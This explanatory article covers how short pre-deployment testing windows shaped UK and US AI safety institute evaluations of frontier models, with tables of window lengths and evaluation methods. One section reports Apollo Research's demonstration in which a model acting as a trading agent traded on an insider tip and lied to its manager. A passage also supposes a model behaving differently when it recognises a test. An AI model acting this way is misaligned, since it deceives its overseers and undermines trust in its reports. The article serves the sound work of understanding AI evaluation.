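# How short pre-deployment testing windows favored established misuse evaluations

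## The institutes, the access agreements and the claim to be tested

A pre-deployment test evaluates an AI model before its public release. Until 2023, most such testing took place inside the companies that built the models. In 2024, two government bodies, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), also began testing unreleased models from developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The companies gave the institutes access voluntarily. Each company chose both the date testers got access and the date of public release, and the testing window between them was often days or weeks.

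Much of the institutes' work concerned misuse, the chance that a person could use a model to do harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. One explanation is that testers who have only a week or two will run the tests they already have, which in 2024 were mostly misuse tests. This is plausible, but so is at least one other explanation, and judging between them requires some knowledge of who the testers were, what the companies had promised them and what a test involves.

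### Two institutes announced in one week

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. ("Frontier AI" is the usual term for the most advanced models.) On 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. In a press release that day, the government said the institute's first task was to "quickly put in place" the means to test new models before launch. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in what the UK government (2025) called a "reset". The abbreviation UK AISI fits both names.

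Kamala Harris, then US vice president, announced the American institute in a speech in London on 1 November 2023, as Perrigo reported in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023). It followed from an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed two days earlier. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name OpenAI used in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The name appears to have changed again since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a report from October, calls the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That would fit the federal government's wider switch from "artificial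 intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill described in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). The center remains a division of the Commerce Department, though according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) its staff now also report informally to the White House.

The two institutes were never of equal size. In early 2025 the British institute had about ten times the budget of the American one, and the gap has not closed. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the British staff at roughly 100 and total government backing at £360 million, against about $10 million for the American institute this year. In February 2024 the British institute had only two dozen researchers and wrote that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Staff numbers matter here because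 a small team with a month may have to limit its testing in the same way as a large team with a week, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

### What the companies promised

The British arrangement began with a Downing Street meeting in May 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each agreed to give Sunak's government access to new models before release. In June Sunak announced this as "early or priority access", but the two sides had settled little beyond that wording. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), British officials first asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which companies guard as their most valuable property. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request when it became clear that a chat interface would be enough for the tests they planned.

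The testers would therefore connect to models on the companies' own computers, which raised a worry that company staff could watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests, and the testers agreed to type no classified information into the models. To test whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, the testers would ask about a harmless one that requires the same experimental skill.

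Without weights, a tester can study only a model's external behaviour, however long the testing window. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that, at that level of access, only the companies could run some of the experiments needed to be more confident that dangerous behaviour is absent. So if some kind of test is missing from the institutes' reports, the reason may be limited access, lack of time, or both.

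The Bletchley summit brought in more companies but added little detail. Ten governments and the European Union took part in the session behind the UK government's chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), together with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, and held that testing should happen both before and after release. The statement does not explicitly require companies to hand over models, and it gives no number of days for testing. Perrigo noted at the time that Sunak did not explain how the deal differed from the promise of the previous summer.

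British officials nevertheless treated it as a firm commitment. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) wrote that companies had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, and that it had begun such tests. In the institute's *Our fourth progress report* (May 2024), its chair, Ian Hogarth, described "real engagement" from the leading companies. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch.

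The American agreements came later and look more formal. On 29 August 2024 US AISI announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each would give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce risks, and US AISI planned to give the companies feedback in collaboration with its British counterpart. The two institutes had signed a memorandum that April committing them to work together on testing.

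The text of the company memoranda does not appear to be public, and NIST's announcement contains no minimum access period, notice period or definition of a major new model. American officials have been no more open about such terms since. The Trump administration settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in August 2026, Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). A month later, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

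Neither institute could compel a company to provide access or stop it from releasing a model. The UK institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that it was "not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. On access, the paper said only that the government would seek for the institute what companies had already pledged to the taskforce. The American memoranda had no legal force either, as Jackson pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). Biden's executive order did impose a different duty, requiring companies to notify the government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share safety test results before release. The British government has planned to give UK AISI a statutory basis, but the institute still had no regulatory power in May 2026.

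With no agreed minimum, the length of a testing window depended on the developer's schedule. An institute could ask for another two weeks, but it had reason to ask politely because it would need the same company's goodwill for the next model. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, and he thought this was hard to avoid under a purely voluntary system.

### From first access to the report

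A test starts when the developer gives the testers access to the unreleased model. The testers connect the model to their own software and prepare it for the tasks. Part of this preparation is elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that the model performs as well as it can. Without elicitation, testers may record a low score for a model that a patient user could get to do much more.

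The measuring itself draws on several methods. Those in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the published account of a joint British and American test in 2024, are typical:

- In question answering, the model responds to a set of questions on some topic, and usually a second model grades the answers against a key.
- In agent tasks, the model works in a virtual environment with software tools, and keeps taking steps until it finishes the task or reaches a limit.
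- In expert probing, a scientist watches the model work, or guides it, to see where its knowledge runs out.
- In red teaming, specialists try to trick the model into answering requests that it should refuse. This is the usual form of a safeguard test, a test of how well a model's protections hold.

UK AISI also uses a slower method, the human uplift study. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung compare it to a randomised controlled trial. The researchers recruit people such as novices or computer science students, let them use AI, and measure whether it helps them complete a potentially harmful task.

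The AI Safety Institute called automated question sets "broad but shallow" and used their results to decide where its experts should test in more depth. Testers also run the same tests on reference models, meaning models already on the market, because a success rate of one third is hard to interpret without knowing whether an earlier model achieved a quarter or a half.

When testing ends, the institute sends its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. In the Claude case, this happened before the public release. There is no pass mark, and neither institute certifies a model as safe. The public may see a summary afterwards, but it is often incomplete because UK AISI withholds results it considers sensitive.

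### Misuse, alignment and established evaluations

A misuse evaluation tests whether a model could help a person cause harm. In 2023, UK AISI commissioned one in which experts at the security company Trail of Bits broke a cyberattack into tasks, such as finding a weakness in a system and copying data out of it. They scored language models on each task against human experts, and concluded that the models available at the time might make a novice faster or more capable at a limited number of these tasks.

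An alignment evaluation tests whether a model itself behaves in ways its developer and users do not intend, such as deceiving them. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, built an example for the Bletchley summit. Its researchers set up a language model as a trading agent for a fictional company and made it aware that insider trading is illegal. They then put it under pressure to improve results and had a simulated colleague give it an inside tip about a coming merger. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time. When its manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it often lied.

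An established evaluation is a test that people have built, checked and tried on other models before access to the new model begins. The 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges that US AISI ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet are an example. They are also a misuse evaluation, since they measure skills a hacker could use.

These definitions don't limit established tests to misuse. "Established" describes a test's history and "misuse" its subject, so an alignment evaluation can also become established. The Apollo example shows why that may take a while. It existed about a year before the joint tests of late 2024, but UK AISI presented it as a demonstration of a single case that should not be used to infer how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

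Some tests fit neither subject. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer, or speed up AI research, measures an ability that could be dangerous even if no person misused it, but doesn't show whether the model is inclined to use that ability. Safeguard tests are closer to misuse, because the safeguards are mainly meant to hinder malicious users. Any count of how much testing was "about misuse" depends on how these tests are classified.

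### The claim in three links

The claim that short windows favored established misuse evaluations is a chain, and it fails if any link does.

1. **The windows were short.** This is a matter of record, wherever a tester or developer has disclosed the dates or the number of days.
2. **Short windows restrict testers to established evaluations.** The mechanism is easy to believe. Ilott and Leung put the work of building UK AISI's test suites at thousands of hours, which no team can fit between first access and a launch a few weeks later. A new test that staff managed to build or try out inside a window would count against this link.
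3. **The established evaluations of 2024 were mostly about misuse.** If a sound alignment evaluation was ready to run and the institutes left it on the shelf, shortage of time is a poor explanation for its absence.

The main rival explanation is that governments had decided to focus on misuse before they received any models to test, and would have run much the same tests even if they had had months to do so. Hogarth lent this some support when UK AISI changed its name, insisting that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security" (Fortune, 2025).

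## How long outside testers had

Nobody, including Anthropic and OpenAI, seems to have published the length of the testing window for either of the two joint tests of late 2024. In their reports on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, the British and American institutes wrote only that they had tested the models during "a limited period". US AISI announced its agreement with Anthropic on 29 August 2024, and Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October. If the American testers had no access before the agreement, they had less than eight weeks, and perhaps much less.

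The evidence for short windows in 2024 is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from other tests whose dates a company or tester disclosed. Independent organisations ran some of these in the same year, and the institutes ran others a year or more later.

### UK AISI and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet

UK AISI had already tested an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the institute tested a "near-final model" and shared its results with US AISI. METR, an independent organisation that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, did what Anthropic called an initial exploration of the same model. The addendum contains no dates for either test.

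Anthropic did not say what kind of access the testers had. A forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* infers that UK AISI got the shallowest kind, because Anthropic would probably have mentioned deeper access. Anthropic used "internal research techniques" to get answers that the model would normally refuse to give, and the word "internal" suggests that outside testers did not have them. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let its outside testers turn safety filters down or off.

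This is an argument from silence, so it is weak. If it is right, though, UK AISI could test less in the days it had than in the same number of days with filters off, because testers would have spent some of that time getting around refusals. The post also raises the concern that, after release, users have far more time than any tester and can use elicitation methods that nobody had thought of during the test.

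### The disclosed lengths

Most of the public dates appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. The blogger miclchen gathered these dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. The list leaves out the many tests with no disclosed length, so it may not be typical of the industry.

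In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed published evaluation reports and found that outside testers had anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 business days. The cases they name are at the short end of that range. They write in one place that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in another that the model's outside evaluators had one week.

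Both statements can be true for UK AISI. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the institute got access on 22 September 2025, seven days before the model's release. It also had to send Anthropic a summary of its findings for the card, so testing probably took less than the full week. The card gives no date for Apollo, so the figure depends on the paper. Anthropic acknowledged that both organisations had delivered their findings "on fairly short notice".

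Many companies and testers report only the days spent testing, not the whole window from access to release, so the length of the window is often unclear. METR received o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 3 September 2024 and finished testing it on 9 September, and OpenAI released it on 12 September. Testing took six days of a nine-day window.

The shortest window was zero. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The table also draws on METR's accounts of its work and on OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

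| Model and release | Tester | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testers | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About 10 weeks before launch (inferred) | miclchen |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | UK AISI; METR | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days of testing in a 15-day window | miclchen |
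| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days of testing in a 9-day window | miclchen |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | UK AISI and US AISI | "A limited period" | Joint report |
| o1, December 2024 | UK AISI and US AISI | "A limited period" | Joint report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version | miclchen; METR |
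| o3, April 2025 | Several, including both institutes | Over 2 weeks for the tester with the longest access | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Outside evaluators | 1 week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7-day window | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
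| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days of testing in an 11-day window | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12-day window, less time for testing | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days of testing | miclchen |
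| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | UK AISI | No access before release | Ticong |

Every government test whose length in days is known dates from September 2025 or later, and all of those tests were short. The 2024 tests may have been short too, but the circumstances were different. A company might have given the institutes longer because they were newer to the work, or less time because it had not yet built the channels for sharing a model. METR's dates for the early o1 models are a closer guide. METR tested those models a few weeks before the joint test of Claude, and they came from one of the same two developers. If the institutes had about as long as METR, they had between one and two weeks.

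In at least one later case, lack of time prevented a test altogether. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, ahead of a launch on 5 February. According to miclchen, citing the system card, Apollo gave no formal assessment of the model because it expected the experiments it wanted to take a long time to develop. This fits the claim that short windows rule out new tests, although Apollo is a private organisation and the case came more than a year after the joint tests.

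The record is incomplete partly because companies control much of what outside testers may publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that results from testing before release fall under a nondisclosure agreement or need its prior approval, and that it makes the final decision on what appears in its system cards. METR (2026) described in some detail what OpenAI had provided for a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw reasoning, but did not report how long the access lasted.

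### Did windows get shorter?

The best-known reporting on testing time concerns OpenAI. In *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, Chivers (2025) summarised an April 2025 Financial Times story reporting that the company had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. The story drew on eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares testing times of less than a week in some cases with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

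The system cards partly support this. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, and outside testers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly ten weeks before its release. METR had seven days to test GPT-4.5. But these were different kinds of work, which had always taken different amounts of time. The early testers were individual experts who tried successive versions while OpenAI was still building the model, whereas METR ran a fixed set of tasks on a model close to release.

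METR tested o1-preview for six days in 2024 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks in late 2025, so its testing windows don't show a steady decline. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that at least one tester of o3 had continuous access for more than two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a simple decline from months to days. However, that answer covers only the longest case, and OpenAI did not name the tester.

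Other developers' answers to the same survey are less informative. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, chose "more than three weeks" but would not name its testers. It also wrote that it "intends" to share its model with them, which leaves some doubt about whether they had received access. xAI had commissioned no outside testing before release.

The Financial Times report is good evidence that people close to OpenAI's testing felt rushed in 2025. It is weaker evidence about the institutes in 2024, because the quotations and figures in these accounts are not specifically about them.

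### Why companies give so little time

The most obvious reason for short testing windows is the release schedule. A developer earns nothing from a finished model until it goes on sale, and a rival may launch first. TechBriefly attributed OpenAI's shorter testing to competition, particularly from developers such as DeepSeek in China, whose models anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues also list delayed releases among the drawbacks of longer tests. Under a voluntary system, the developer bears the delay, while the public gets most of the benefit from them.

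Testers also lose time because the model often isn't finished when testing starts. According to METR's log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received an early checkpoint (a version of the model saved during development) on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second one as final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR's published results all come from after the warning, except those that clearly concern the early checkpoint, so the first eight days of the two-week test produced few of the final figures.

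In the developers' defence, earlier access would have increased the risk that outside testers measured a model no customer would use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 both describe tests of many versions from different stages of training. Some versions did better on chemical, biological and nuclear questions, and others on hacking or on working without supervision. Anthropic dealt with this by counting the highest score that any version reached, which an outside tester with only one or two versions can't do.

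This matters more in some cases than in others. After the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found no significant differences between the versions it had shared and the released version in the behaviour that it and the testers had studied. Those were late versions, though, so we can't infer from this finding whether a version from a month earlier would have worked as well for testing.

Giving testers deeper access to a model also raises security concerns. They could learn things about its design that competitors want, or find ways around its safeguards that would help an attacker if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues think such leaks are unlikely and describe ways to guard against them, such as accounts that expire automatically and a company liaison who coordinates the test. Those measures take staff time, and the people who know how to set them up may be busy in the weeks before a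 launch, when a developer's evaluation staff have their own tests to finish. The Opus 4.6 system card has a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", so time pressure evidently affected the developer's own testing too.

Developers can also argue that many releases don't need a month. Anthropic described the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an evolution of the Claude 3 family. Anthropic's policy called for a full set of evaluations after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of how much training went into a model, and the new model had not reached that threshold. The company tested it anyway and invited outsiders to do the same. METR needed only two weeks to judge GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement on its predecessor.

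The weakness in that argument is that somebody has to decide a model is a small step before the tests have shown it. METR based its judgment partly on written assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including one that no known evidence contradicted METR's main results. A tester without such assurances would need longer to reach the same conclusion.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company that cannot extend a test could partly compensate by giving testers deeper access to the model. For example, testers who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word can get a statistically reliable result from fewer attempts. More background information about the model can also help, but only up to a point, because testers in a hurry have no time to read it.

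The same researchers write that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities and rely on existing tools and public benchmarks. These testers usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed. This is close to the claim that short windows restrict testers to established evaluations. The researchers based their judgment on published reports and conversations with experts, and nobody seems to have run the same test twice with different amounts of time. Their comparison of window lengths also assumes that the number of staff stays the same, so that every extra week adds hours of expert work. A small institute testing several models at once might not be able to use a longer window fully.

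### Twenty business days and "up to" thirty

Rule-makers have since begun to specify how long testing should take. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, says that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. Twenty business days is four times as long as UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

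The word "most" in the Code leaves room for exceptions, and a developer can argue that a particular test is one of them. Charnock and colleagues describe the sentence in one place as a statement of what is appropriate and in another as something the Code "requires", but the first description is closer to the text. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators from the same year, is milder than the Code. In the passage miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems", a category that would exclude many of the smaller updates companies release between major models.

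There is little sign yet that the Code has changed how long outside testers get. None of the later tests of known length in the table reached 20 business days. This doesn't show that any developer broke the Code, because the table leaves out some tests and covers only outside testers. A company's own staff may have tested a model for months.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 provides for government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The full period would give government testers about 21 business days, slightly more than the European figure. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model three days before launch would still be within the order's terms. No company or agency appears to have disclosed how long government testers have had under the order.

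## How the institutes designed tests to fit the time

UK AISI published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* on 24 October 2024, two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute named "delivering rigorous evaluations to tight timelines" as a key challenge, particularly before a model's release, and explained how it was trying to cope. The post covers only British practice, though the two institutes had begun joint testing by then. It is good evidence on whether short windows restrict testers to established evaluations, because it comes from the testers themselves and dates from the weeks in question.

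### What each method costs

The institute used four methods, which differ in how much of the work staff can finish before a model arrives. They can finish most of the work for question sets. Subject experts write open-ended questions and a grading rubric for each one. Staff then adjust the instructions to the grading model and check its marks against those of human experts. After that, running the set on a new model takes little effort. In a September 2024 post, UK AISI called the method a common technique for "quickly assessing AI capabilities".

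Agent tasks follow the same pattern. Many of the institute's tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Engineers have to build the system beforehand, but scoring is automatic because the model either finds the flag or doesn't.

Expert red teaming takes specialists' time during the testing window itself. UK AISI uses the term for both expert probing and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A specialist might take the model through the steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. Red teaming gives more insight than an automated score, but testers usually try each scenario only once, so they learn little about how often the model would succeed.

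Human uplift studies require the most resources, and the institute considered it impractical to run them on every subject of concern. But they help testers interpret the less intensive tests, because it is hard to know whether a score of 60% on a question set is alarming without some evidence of how much AI helps real people.

The durations in this table are UK AISI's estimates from 2024.

| Method | Work before access | Work during the window | Duration |
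|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Writing questions and rubrics, checking the grading model | Elicitation, running the set, checking results | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and report |
| Agent tasks | Building computer environments and tools | Elicitation, running the tasks, checking results | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and report |
| Expert red teaming | Choosing scenarios, finding specialists | Specialists' hours with the model | 1–2 weeks in limited form, several weeks in full |
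| Human uplift study | Designing tasks, recruiting participants | Observing participants, grading their work | Several weeks |

### Three tiers of testing

UK AISI sorted these methods into three tiers, and its testers were to move up a tier only when they had a reason. The light tier consists of automated tests, which can cover many subjects at once. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. The institute had low confidence that such tests reveal the most a model can do.

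If the results suggest that the model is more capable than earlier ones in a worrying subject, testers go on to the standard tier. Staff adjust prompts and tools by hand for the model and develop new attacks on it. They may also read individual successes and failures, and bring in experts for some red teaming. This takes one to two weeks. A large jump in capability, or a worrying result from the standard tier, leads to the elevated tier, which involves full expert red teaming and possibly a human uplift study. The institute estimated that this tier would take "several weeks".

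It's unclear how closely the 2024 tests followed this scheme. UK AISI called the tiers its "current pilot approach" and, shortly afterwards, its "ideal end state", so the post may describe what the institute planned to do as much as what it was doing.

The standard tier left time for some new work. In two weeks, testers could invent an attack, or build better tools for a model that seemed to perform poorly with the old ones. But this work improved existing lines of testing rather than adding new subjects.

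The rule for moving up a tier made it even harder to add a subject, because a surprising score could only come from a subject that already had a quick test. If the institute had no automated test for deception, for example, no result could lead its testers to a slower one, and they might not test for deception even if they had a month.

### Approval before the model arrived

UK AISI tried to prepare as much as it could before a testing window opened. Before connecting the new model, staff designed and documented the experiments, had research directors and outside advisors review them, and drafted the report of results. The institute compared this to "preregistration", the scientific practice of recording a study's methods before collecting data.

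The paperwork covered the risk a test addressed, the test's tasks and scoring, the results to compare against, guidelines for elicitation, and the headline statements staff expected to make. Staff left only the final prompts, tools and settings until they had access to the model, because they had to try them on it before choosing.

A test invented in response to the new model would have struggled to get through this process. Suppose that on the third day testers noticed the model behaving differently whenever it seemed to recognise a test. To measure this, they would need tasks, a scoring method, a round of review and results from reference models. The institute already had reference results for its established tests, because it regularly ran them on publicly available models. For the new test, staff would have to produce these results in the same few days, while running everything else.

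The post doesn't prohibit informal exploration, and testers could presumably tell the developer about anything odd they saw. But staff would have had trouble finding room for a chance observation in a report they had largely drafted before they got access to the model.

The institute's own explanation ties its preregistration to short testing windows. It wrote that evaluators often face time pressure, for example when release is imminent, and that this makes quality checks difficult. It designed its tests in advance so that staff could run them immediately. Preregistration alone would not prove time pressure, because other sciences use it to stop researchers from adjusting their methods to suit their results, and a team with a year to spare might well adopt it.

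Short testing windows could hurt elicitation most, because it had to happen within them. UK AISI said it was an open question how much effort to spend adapting its methods to each model when time was limited. It also wanted companies to provide a version of the model not trained to refuse requests, the ability to turn safeguards off, and regular discussions with the staff who knew the model best. Each would save testers time as well as improve their results.

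### An illustration with 5, 10 and 20 working days

UK AISI's estimates allow a rough calculation of which tiers fit into a given window. The assumptions are that the light tests take three days, the standard tier takes five to ten, and the elevated tier takes 15 working days (counting "several weeks" as three). Another assumption is that testers act on a surprising result at once, without waiting for the finished report.

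| Window | Light tier | Standard tier | Elevated tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Fits, with 2 days for checks and report | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 10 days | Fits | Fits if it takes 7 days or less, including checks and report | Does not fit |
| 20 days | Fits | Fits, with 7 to 12 days left over | Does not fit after the other two |

Going through all three tiers in order takes at least 23 days on these assumptions. That is longer than the 20 business days in the European code and far longer than the one to two weeks the institutes probably had in late 2024. A team with 20 days could still do elevated testing if it started on the first day, without waiting for a reason, but it would then use its specialists' time on every model, including those that turned out to be minor updates.

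### Why more computers shorten some tests and not others

A set of 40 agent tasks with 10 attempts at each requires 400 runs. If each run takes two hours (an assumed figure), running them one after another takes more than a month, but running 100 at a time takes eight hours. No run depends on the result of another, so the main limits are the number of computers and the amount of traffic the developer allows.

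Testers can save further time by skipping unnecessary runs. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) presented optstop, a program that stops repeating a task once the estimate of the model's score is precise enough or has stabilized. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. The savings depend on how many more runs were planned than needed. The program requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since one success at a dangerous task may be exactly what testers are looking for.

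Studies of people are much harder to speed up. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. The participants came to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Some of that time depended on how fast cells grow, because the participants had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth.

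The preparation took far longer. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that it took four people's full attention for over a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, between his figures of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. He therefore considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

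In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. The interviewees' studies had a median of 110 participants. They said that models changed mid-study and that control groups were hard to keep away from AI. Studies without laboratory work can also be slow. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy worked through biology questions over two months.

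A large uplift study before release is possible, however. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model at Amazon. They invited more than 7,000 people, vetted over 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 usable participants. Each participant took part on one or both of two days, writing a plan for a fictional attack with or without the model's help. Each plan's score combined four to six expert ratings, for a total of over 2,000 ratings.

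This study shows that participants can need only a few hours with a model if their task is to write a plan rather than grow cells. Recruitment can also start before the model is ready, so UK AISI could in principle have kept a pool of vetted volunteers ready, as it did with question sets. But the grading would still have taken place during the testing window or after it. Amazon also had the advantage, which no outside tester has, of controlling both the model and the release date. It changed the model and tested it again before wider release.

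Short windows favored automated tests that were ready to run, whether or not they tested for misuse. Human uplift studies, which are misuse evaluations, were the slowest method the institute had. An automated alignment evaluation can spread over 100 computers as easily as a hacking challenge can.

### Whether a quick result can stand in for a slow one

The tier system works only if the light tests detect dangerous abilities when they are present. Whether they do is a key open scientific question, according to UK AISI. If a light test misses a dangerous ability, its score is reassuring, and testers lose the reason to run the slower test that might have found it.

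In biology, the quick tests may instead overstate how much AI helps. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about problems in their own specialties, according to METR. Hong and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory that summer, and 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The difference is too small to be meaningful. Novices with AI tended to get further through the individual steps, and so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, testers who relied on the question scores would probably have expected a much larger effect.

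Righetti proposes running the slow human trials separately from model releases, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check what the quick tests mean. Companies would still run quick tests on every model. This only works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the model. In proposing this, Righetti also accepts that rigorous human trials don't fit commercial launch schedules.

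For agent tasks, the greater danger is a score that is too low. Testers stop an agent once it has used a set number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens on a set of hacking tasks. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

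A later, larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested six models on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without it. The researchers allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, and added existing results from two hacking tests with limits of 50 and 100 million.

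Raising the token limit helped more in some subjects than in others. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, scores rose by almost 12 percentage points on average when the limit went from 1 million tokens to 10 million, although this rests on only 12 problems. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, showed a similar gain between 64,000 tokens and 5 million. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a limit more than 600 times the usual one added just 0.3 points. Two programming benchmarks also gained little, but their usual limits were already in the millions.

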